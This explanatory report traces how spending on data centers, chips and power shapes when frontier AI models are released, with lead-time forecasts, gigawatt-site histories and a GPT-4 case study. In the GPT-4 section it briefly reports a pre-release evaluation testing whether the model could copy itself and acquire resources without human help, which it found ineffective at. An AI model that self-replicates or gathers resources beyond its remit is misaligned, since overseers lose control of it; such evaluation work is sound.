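# How investment in computing infrastructure affects when frontier AI models are released

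## From investment to a public model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers create these models by running very large calculations on specialized chips in data centers. They then use similar chips to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Compute means either the computing capacity used for both activities or the amount of calculation done with it. Building that capacity requires heavy capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment), and companies commit much of the money months or years before anyone can use the resulting model.

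The link between infrastructure spending and release dates is fairly loose. New capacity can make a larger model possible or let developers release a model of a given size sooner. But developers also release models that needed no new construction, and they sometimes hold back models that are ready. Lead time is the time from the decision to fund a project to when someone can use its product. That product may be a working data center or a public model, so a lead time means little unless its start and end points are stated. Release lag is the narrower interval from the end of a model's training to its public release.

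### The steps in order

Funding comes first. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of AI data centers, estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. About $26 billion of the total goes to servers and networking, and the other $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works.

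The company that trains a model often doesn't build the computing infrastructure it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); they rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. So "the decision to fund" may mean a developer's rental contract, a cloud provider's chip order or a bank's loan, each with its own date. A lender or landlord who doubts that a young AI company will keep paying may ask for a backstop, a promise by a financially stronger company to cover part of the loss if the payments stop.

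The builder then needs a site, permits and electricity. Local authorities in the United States typically require building, water and air-quality permits. Data centers need the air-quality permit because they keep diesel generators for emergencies. Nearly every large site eventually connects to the grid, but some builders install their own power plant so they can open before the grid connection is ready.

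Construction overlaps with many of the other steps, and work on different parts of a campus can happen at the same time. Crews can clear land for a fourth building while electricians fit out the second. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a building's roof being finished and its first operation, to allow for interior work and the installation of server racks and networking. It allows longer if cooling or power equipment is missing. In March 2026, Epoch AI recorded two buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, that looked complete but were not yet fully operational, one of them past the date in a regulatory filing.

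Chips can be ordered before a data hall is ready, but they can't run until it has power and cooling. After delivery, technicians install and connect the chips and test them together, since a large training run needs thousands of them working in step. Enough chips are sold but not yet working to distort industry totals. Analysts count mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were working if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two. In May 2025, CoreWeave said its installations took about three months, and by the end of that year it said they were done "within weeks".

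Developers can do most of the work that precedes a model on older chips, before a new data center is built. Ahead of the final training run, which produces the released model, their staff test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. This work takes up most of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but all three are well below half.

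Pre-training is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It can't begin until enough chips are working in one cluster (or several linked ones) and experiments have settled the training recipe. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into a usable product, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pre-training supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. A model must finish pre-training before its post-training begins, although a team can write the practice tasks and try its methods on smaller models beforehand. Pre-training loss measures how poorly a base model predicts text it has not seen, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the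 frontier*, notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pre-training.

Safety testing can begin on intermediate versions, but the last round needs the finished model, so at least some testing falls within the release lag. Legal duties can start much earlier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching, or looking likely to reach, 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

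Many developers then make a limited release, only to selected organizations, before general release to the public. They can run further safety tests during the limited release. General release also requires enough spare compute to serve everyone who wants to use the model.

Pre-training therefore starts once both the physical work (money, site, power, building, chips) and the research (experiments, data, methods) are ready. If a data center opens three months late, the model isn't delayed as long as the researchers needed those months anyway. Opening it early doesn't help if the training methods aren't ready.

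### Four dates for one data center

A data center has at least four dates (announcement, groundbreaking, first operation and full capacity), but press coverage tends to give only one.

An announcement states a company's intent to build, and it may come before the company has permits or after site work has begun. While searching satellite images for a Meta data center in Ohio, Epoch's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. Groundbreaking is easier to establish because satellite images show cleared land, though cloud cover and gaps between images make the date less precise.

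According to Epoch AI, some companies date a site's first operation from when it starts drawing operational power, and others from when a computing cluster first comes online. Full capacity can come much later, since large sites open in stages. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI forecast eighteen months between the first phase and full operation of Microsoft's Fairwater site, and complained that company announcements often leave such stages out. Reaching the popular one-gigawatt mark means only that at least one gigawatt is running, not that the site is complete. The figure usually refers to total facility power, which Epoch AI puts at 20–50% above IT power.

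In a hypothetical project, a company announces a data center in January 2025, breaks ground in April, switches on the first hall in March 2026 and finishes in September 2027. The project took 11 months from groundbreaking to first operation and 32 months from announcement to full capacity. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants to look fast will quote the first. For dating a model, the relevant end point usually falls between first operation and full capacity, when enough chips were working together to start the training run, but companies seldom publish that date.

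### The compute in a training run

The amount of compute that goes into a model follows from four quantities:

**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP per second it can perform. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a real run achieves. It stays well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

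Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 35% utilization. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. The cluster in the example would pass the European notification threshold in a little over three days. Outsiders usually assume that the largest runs take three to four months, according to a LessWrong comment (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*), so ninety days is at the short end of that range.

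The total depends heavily on the inputs. Raising utilization from 30% to 50%, the typical range, raises the total from 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶. Number format matters more. The figure of 10¹⁵ applies to 16-bit arithmetic, but the same chip peaks at about twice that speed with less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use. Epoch also bases its H100-equivalents on the 8-bit speed, so multiplying them by 10¹⁵ gives a result that is too low by a factor of two. Reinforcement learning lowers the estimate. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, which keeps chips less busy than pre-training does, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for it. These errors compound for models whose developers disclose little. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-4 speculative, a grade that allows for an error of about thirtyfold in either direction.

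The formula also shows when waiting for new chips saves time. With 50,000 chips instead of 100,000, the run in the example takes 180 days. A developer who has 50,000 working today and expects another 50,000 in 90 days will finish on day 180 whether it starts now or waits and trains at double speed. If the delivery slips past day 90, waiting makes the run finish later. An expansion therefore brings a given model forward only when it arrives soon or is very large compared with what the developer already has. More often, it allows a bigger model that would have taken most of a year to train on the old cluster.

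### One stock of chips

A training run on 100,000 H100s looks small compared with the leading developers' computing capacity. By Epoch's median estimate, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so such a run would have taken up about 6% of its capacity. Why would OpenAI need a new data center to train a new model?

Training, experiments and inference all use the same stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference for around a billion users. If the 2024 proportions still hold, experiments take most of the R&D half, and the final training run gets a share of what is left. That run needs all its chips at once, in well-connected clusters, while experiments can use whatever chips are free.

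Cause and effect are hard to trace because training and serving users draw on the same stock of chips. A new site that only serves users may still speed up the next model by freeing older clusters for training. A popular release may delay its successor by using chips that researchers had counted on. A developer short of chips can also finish training on time and then ration the model through a limited release, usage caps or high prices. Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened, since cloud providers and their customers tend not to disclose who uses which data center.

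### New base models and updates

Many releases involve no new pre-training. The developer gives an existing base model more or better post-training and releases the result under a new name or version number. Such an update needs far fewer chips in one place than pre-training does, and no new data center.

The gains can still be large. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. GPT-5 is the best-known case of a major release on a smaller budget. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new post-training methods could match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, $20 million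 of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training achieves what previously took $200 million plus $2 million. Epoch suggests that OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that this would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. Epoch is inferring OpenAI's reasons from the outside, and its cost figures are rough.

OpenAI's own data fit the broader pattern. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read the chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress to late 2025 came from post-training, except for GPT-4.5. Similar loss doesn't prove that two models share a base, and the loss was measured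 on little test data. Still, the chart is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which each release waits for a larger cluster.

That period seems to be over. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki (2026) released the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also gives a reason to expect base models to keep mattering. In this account, other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from large-scale predictive training. Updates to an old base model can still achieve a lot, but if Pachocki is right, they depend on what that model learned in pretraining.

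Version numbers don't indicate whether a release came from a new training run or from further work on an existing model. Analysts make this distinction by looking for a new training run, and Epoch AI excludes models fine-tuned from an existing base when it measures the growth of training compute. The European Commission likewise treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same life cycle. Without such a rule, it is easy to match a data center's opening with the next model released and report a lead time between two unrelated events.

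### Three questions for each case

A signed contract or chip order is better evidence of what a company has committed, and when, than an announced total, which may combine firm purchases with options and purchases the company only hopes to make. A developer that rents computing infrastructure can commit many months before or after the owner does.

The useful date for new computing capacity is when enough chips were running for the job at hand, whether training or inference. If no one has published that date, satellite images, permits and company statements can narrow it to a range of possible dates.

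If a cluster was finished before the training recipe was ready, research delayed the release. If the model was already trained, the cause may have been safety testing, a shortage of chips for inference, or a decision about when to face a competitor. Compute delayed the model only if the rest of the work was ready and the chips were not. Showing this requires evidence of how far both the research and the construction had progressed.

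## How lead times grow with the size of the investment

A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but if it needs a million it has to wait for buildings and a power supply. Beyond that scale, the industry needs new chip factories. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that these lengthening lead times would soon slow the growth of AI compute. Each step up in scale takes longer to deliver than the last, and investors want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next.

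Epoch counts lead time from the planning of a new model to its deployment. In practice, most of its estimates measure the wait for hardware, and their start and end points are imprecise. For a chip factory, the lead time begins when investors can credibly signal that they will pay and ends somewhere between the first chips and full production.

| What the developer depends on | Spending on compute | Estimated lead time (years) |
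|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The dollar figures are what a developer spends on compute, not the price of a factory. Existing factories might no longer be enough once that spending reaches $300 billion.

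The shorter estimates are based on what suppliers offered at the time. Cloud providers let customers reserve up to about a thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a two-month training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips when it expanded a research cluster. Epoch estimated one to three years for very large data centers alone. Including power plants raised the estimate, because the largest American ones have historically taken two to six years to build.

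Upgrading or building a chip factory takes even longer. Most of the equipment for an upgrade comes from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, which delivers 12 to 18 months after an order. The factory then has to install the equipment and increase the share of usable chips. Epoch's example of a new factory was the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Construction was expected to take around three years, and permits and site preparation can add several more.

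Lead times grow from almost nothing for a $30 million investment to four or five years for a $300 billion one. The investment grows tenfold four times over that range, hence Epoch's rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. The rule is a rough fit to six rows of estimates, and near the end of the same essay Epoch instead gives an increase of eight months per tenfold step.

### Why longer waits would slow growth

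If investors were sure of their returns, they could order several expansions at once and start the slowest first, so long lead times would matter little. Epoch expected them to be much more careful. In an economic model called GATE, the best course is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch calls this result dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data center needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold expansion would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. An investor who overestimated the returns at that scale would lose an enormous sum.

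Epoch assumed that investors would expand their investment in stages, perhaps tenfold each time, and would sell the resulting products and check the revenue before deciding on another stage. They can make that decision about once a year if the lead time from order to product is six months, but have to wait four years to see the revenue if the lead time is four years.

The argument concerns a developer's total compute. Epoch thought the compute used in the largest training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers could give training a larger share of their chips. After that, the slower growth in total compute would limit the size of new models. It might limit experiments sooner, which would slow the improvements in method that let developers release better models without more chips.

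### From 2030 to 2035

Epoch's worked example starts from OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the time needed to reach a trillion dollars is:

**log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years**

Counting from mid-2025, that gives late 2030. A trillion dollars is about 1.8 tenfold increases above $15 billion, so applying the rule of one extra year per tenfold increase once delays the date by 1.8 years, to 2032. However, Epoch estimates that the trillion-dollar cluster will arrive around 2035.

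The later date requires the delays to accumulate, which happens if each round of investment starts only when the previous one has finished. Assuming that the stock grows 2.2-fold per round roughly reproduces Epoch's result. Each round then takes log₁₀(2.2), or about 0.34, years longer than the last. The first round takes one year, the second 1.34, the third 1.68, and the fifth 2.37. The stock reaches $160 billion in mid-2029 (a year late) and $350 billion in mid-2031 (two years late). It passes a trillion dollars in late 2034, a third of the way through the sixth round.

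The forecast date is sensitive to how much lead time each tenfold increase in investment adds. With eight months, the same calculation gives mid-2033. With four months, which Epoch also considered plausible, it gives early 2032. Overlapping rounds of investment would also bring the date forward. If a developer orders its fourth expansion while the third is still under construction, the fourth doesn't have to wait out the full delay of the third. The forecast of 2035 therefore depends at least as much on the assumption that investors wait for one round to finish before funding the next as on how long a data center or chip factory takes to build.

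### Ways around the delay

Very large sites open in stages, so Epoch chose estimates near the low end of its ranges. It also warned that staging may save less time than it seems to, because a company may want to see the first buildings succeed before it commits to later ones.

Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding. Some builders are also much faster than others. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while Epoch considered two years typical for a project of that size. A government prepared to spend heavily might get similar speed elsewhere. Epoch accepted these possibilities but noted that there was little evidence on how much time extra money saves. It also mentioned robots and AI-designed projects, which it called very speculative. Overall, it expected that none of this would shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown.

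The assumption about investors looks weaker than it did in 2025. Epoch had conceded that better benchmarks, or better ways of predicting economic value, might let investors decide before a product was on sale. By 2026 some lenders were committing money without either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped that year. The lenders on the largest deal are paying out in about 16 stages, each of which depends on equipment arriving rather than on what the previous equipment has earned. This is close to the opposite of the behavior Epoch's forecast assumed, though it involves only one developer, and the lenders had backstops from Google and Broadcom.

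### How long gigawatt sites have taken

In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power, including forecasts for sites that hadn't yet done so. It expected five of them to reach one gigawatt during 2026. A year later, most of those forecasts can be checked against the dated histories in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and its companion pages *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Meta Prometheus*.

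| Site | Land clearing | First operation | One gigawatt | Forecast for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 (8 months) | Jun 2026 (16 months) | Feb 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 (16 months) | Mar 2026 (25 months) | Jan 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | Sep 2025 (16 months) | Nov 2026 (29 months) | Jul 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 (30 months) | not reached | Mar 2026 |
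| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | Sep 2025 (41 months) | not reached | May 2026 |

The months in brackets count from land clearing. Epoch's histories give IT power, so the one-gigawatt dates depend on a conversion between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the usual ratios of facility power to IT power as 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

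All five sites missed the forecast, but only Prometheus is clearly and seriously late. The three that reached a gigawatt did so two to four months late, which isn't much more than the measurement error, since Epoch AI expects four in five of its dates for the largest sites to be accurate to within three months. Abilene's November date is itself an estimate based on the pace of its earlier buildings. Fairwater Atlanta was a borderline case from the start, and with 636 megawatts of IT power it remains below a gigawatt on either ratio.

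The table shows no sign that bigger sites take longer to open. Colossus 2 is the largest and opened fastest, partly because xAI (now SpaceXAI) began with an existing building. Prometheus has the longest interval mainly because Meta cleared the first land in 2022 and began another part of the site only in June 2025. But these intervals start at land clearing. The full lead time, from funding to first operation, also includes finding a site, signing contracts and getting permits, which may well take longer for larger projects.

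Completion dates fit Epoch's argument somewhat better. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers seven American sites for OpenAI. Five of them, with planned facility power of 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts, began construction between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch expected all five to finish in late 2028, about three years after starting. The Abilene site, at 1.2 gigawatts, took less than two and a half years. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, because the site in Milam County, Texas, is the same size as Abilene and has one of the longest schedules. OpenAI can also get some capacity in less than three years, since the developer in Shackelford County, Texas, planned to hand over its first building in late 2026.

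Expected completion dates for large final phases also change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the second quarter of 2028. The expected date for Meta's Hyperion has moved earlier, from 2029 or 2030 to 2028.

### What holds up construction

Power is the best-documented cause of delay. Builders in the United States face long queues for grid connections, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites use their own gas plants to avoid the wait. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the plan for Abilene was to start on gas and connect to the grid as the site grew. Some developers never intend to connect. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still featured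 entirely off-grid power generation.

A company that builds its own gas plant doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but it does have to wait for turbines. At Prometheus, Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly. It cleared land for the northern group of tents in June 2025, and five had roofs by January 2026. The power took much longer. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists two 200-megawatt gas plants for the site, both with a target date in the third quarter of 2026. Drone footage from late August showed about 69% of the turbine capacity running at the southern plant and four of the six southern tents in use. The northern tents looked complete, but footage from earlier that month had shown no turbines running at the plant meant to power them.

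Epoch estimates that both plants were fully working by the end of November 2026. A third set of six tents depends on another plant, and Epoch doesn't expect those tents to operate before that plant's scheduled date in the third quarter of 2028. The tents have to wait for the plants, so building the tents faster would have gained Meta almost nothing.

Permits can delay a project before any construction is visible in satellite images. xAI installed the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Lordstown, Ohio, home to one of the Stargate sites, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. For chip factories, Epoch's 2025 essay noted that federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but said the current political climate would probably shorten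 them.

Manufacturers package each AI processor with stacks of fast memory, so a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can hold back finished chips even when there are enough processors. Epoch's histories don't attribute a delay at any of these five sites to either shortage. Such a shortage would show up first in sales across the industry, which have kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing capacity of the chips shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Better chips let suppliers add compute faster than they add factory output, which postpones when the industry needs the slowest item in Epoch's table.

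Labor is harder to assess. Epoch left out the time needed to train enough workers to greatly expand chip production, and acknowledged that overlooked bottlenecks like this could make the slowdown worse than predicted.

### Growth since the forecast

The largest single data center has grown quickly since 2024. These are the successive records, in H100-equivalents:

| Date | Site | Computing capacity |
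|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| Jun 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 390,000 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| Jun 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When it varied the data to reflect measurement error, the annual rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Its list at the time included two records for Prometheus, but the table omits them because Epoch AI's later history of the site shows that the buildings they relied on weren't running yet. The table also omits a one-day lead for Fairwater Atlanta in June 2026 because the dates aren't precise enough to establish such a short lead.

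For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. The two studies measure somewhat different things, but comparing them shows no sign of a slowdown. Part of the recent growth comes from more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power doubles every ten months, and it is this growth in power that requires new substations and turbines.

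Epoch also predicted a pause. In June it expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with a return to the trend around the end of that year, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would open. That pause now looks shorter. On November 27, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Epoch raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, correcting its earlier figure rather than reporting new construction. The seven-month trend gives about 1.4 million for that date. Epoch also raised the site's planned final size to 2.1 million. In August it had expected the last building in early 2027, when the trend reaches about 1.9 million. If that date holds, the largest site will be well below the trend only from about April 2027 until mid-November, when the Cedar Rapids site overtakes Colossus 2 according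 to Epoch's June list. A gap of several months between a few giant projects is weak evidence for longer lead times, especially since developers can spread their chips across many sites.

Developers' spending tests Epoch's forecast more directly, since the forecast was about their total compute. Epoch's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 example assumed 2.2-fold growth for OpenAI before any slowdown. The estimated rates are trends over several years, so growth could have slowed somewhat recently, but OpenAI hasn't obviously dropped below the path that was supposed to be too fast.

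The computing capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Most of that slowdown happened before Epoch AI made its forecast. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Capital expenditure has kept rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $1 billion more than Epoch projected in February. On the same trend, they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) covers a different group, the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators, and puts their spending at nearly $750 billion for 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. More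 than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September.

This could still end the way Epoch described. In June 2026 it calculated that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position need more money from lenders and shareholders, who can insist on seeing returns first. But Epoch's researchers also estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only three- to fourfold, and as long as that continues, investors have little reason to wait.

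The 2026 data contradict the prediction that growth would slow soon, but they can't yet show whether a trillion-dollar cluster will arrive nearer to 2030 or 2035, because the two paths start close together. In the calculation above, OpenAI's compute in December 2026 would be worth about $46 billion without longer lead times and $42 billion with them, a difference well within the error of such estimates. By the end of 2028, the figures would be about $237 billion and $125 billion, far enough apart to tell which path OpenAI is on.

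## Microsoft's clusters and GPT-4

GPT-4 reached the public in March 2023, nearly 44 months after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. Microsoft didn't have to construct a building for it, because Iowa already had a suitable data center. The case therefore shows how long it took to design and connect a very large cluster, train a model on it and prepare the model for release. Most of the dates come from the two companies, but the number of chips doesn't, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

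### From the investment to the cluster

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI on July 22, 2019. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the two companies would develop supercomputers within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft had no supercomputer as large as OpenAI needed. According to The Star's *Microsoft strung together tens of thousands of chips in a pricey supercomputer* (2023), Microsoft wasn't sure it could build one in Azure without something breaking.

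The investment first produced a single system with 10,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work), which Microsoft built exclusively for OpenAI and announced at its Build conference. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020) dates the announcement to May 19, 2020, ten months after the investment. OpenAI had already used the machine to train GPT-3 by then, so it was running less than ten months after the investment. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper nine days after the announcement. Microsoft executives have since given both 2019 and 2020 as the year they built the machine.

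GPT-4 needed a second, larger machine. In its March 2023 launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding its software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, and that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run" of the system. That means the design work began around March 2021 and the system was handling large training runs by about March 2022. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later said that the company delivered the machine for GPT-4 in 2022, which is consistent with these dates. Epoch AI puts the cluster's size at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. TechCentral reports only that Microsoft had to connect "tens of thousands" of them.

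Connecting the chips was the hard part. During training, they repeatedly stop to exchange results, and none can start more work until the exchange is complete. Nidhi Chappell, Microsoft's head of product for Azure's AI infrastructure, said in the company's account of the project that the suppliers had never tested their chips and networking equipment at that scale. Microsoft added capacity in steps and checked how far it could push the cooling and backup power. The cluster may therefore still have been growing when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

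The first large run came about a year after design began, at the short end of the one to two years that Epoch AI allows for a new data center. The existing building helps explain the speed. According to Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI*, the company opened its first data center in West Des Moines in 2012, and the physical infrastructure for a supercomputer was in place when the partnership with OpenAI began.

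The lead time from funding to a working cluster is harder to state because it isn't clear which investment to count from. Microsoft (2023) mentions a further investment in 2021 but doesn't give the month. If that investment paid for the GPT-4 cluster, the lead time was between three and fifteen months. From the 2019 investment, it was about 32 months, but OpenAI had the first cluster for most of that period and wasn't simply waiting for the second.

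### The training run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and testing, dates the end of training to August 2022. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the length of the run at 90 to 100 days. Training must then have started between late April and early June 2022.

An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 95 days contain 8,208,000 seconds. At 35% utilization, the cluster would have performed:

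**25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8,208,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The 10,000 chips in the 2020 machine were Nvidia V100s, which peak at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the machine had about a sixth of the newer cluster's peak speed. At the same utilization, training GPT-4 on it would have taken almost 20 months, so a run started in May 2022 would have finished around the end of 2023. The inputs are rough, but no plausible correction would make the old cluster a practical choice. The new infrastructure clearly let OpenAI train GPT-4 sooner, or attempt a model of that size at all.

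OpenAI may have needed more than chips before it could train GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 run exposed bugs, and OpenAI also used the period to improve what it calls its theoretical foundations. It credits this work for the unusual stability of the GPT-4 run. Its researchers had also developed a way to predict a large model's results from those of small ones, since a run of that size leaves little room for trial and error. Shortly after the run began, they accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also predicted its results on a test of programming ability, using models trained with up to a thousandth of its compute, and registered those predictions before training ended.

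The research and the new cluster became ready at about the same time, partly because engineers could find some of the cluster's faults only by training a large model on it. Data probably did not delay training, since most of GPT-4's training data stops in September 2021, more than seven months before the earliest likely start of training.

NewsNation's *Artificial intelligence technology behind ChatGPT was built in Iowa* reports that Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons of water to its Iowa data centers in July 2022, roughly 6% of all the water used in the district. This is weak evidence of when GPT-4 was trained, because Microsoft draws water for cooling there only when the temperature is above about 85 degrees Fahrenheit, so hot July weather could also explain the water use.

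| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investment to first cluster | Jul 22, 2019 | by May 19, 2020 | under 10 months |
| Design of GPT-4's cluster to first large run | about Mar 2021 | about Mar 2022 | about 12 months |
| First investment to GPT-4's cluster | Jul 22, 2019 | about Mar 2022 | about 32 months |
| GPT-4's cluster to trained model | about Mar 2022 | Aug 2022 | about 5 months |
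| Trained model to release | Aug 2022 | Mar 14, 2023 | 6.5–7.5 months |

### Why the release took another seven months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). The wait from the end of training to release was about twice as long as the training run, and longer than the roughly five months from GPT-3.5's test run to the end of training.

Safety work and further post-training filled most of the lag before GPT-4's release. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous or unreliable behavior in early versions. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that it was ineffective at both. OpenAI used such findings to retrain the model, and ran an internal adversarial test of the launch version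 on March 10, four days before release. OpenAI describes this period as six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration, which leaves at most about six weeks of the lag unexplained.

The August date when GPT-4 "finished training" most likely marks the end of pre-training. Some post-training must have come later, because OpenAI writes that it also aligned GPT-4 using lessons from ChatGPT, which it released only in November 2022. GPT-4 may have been released weeks after the last change to the model, but OpenAI hasn't published the date of that change.

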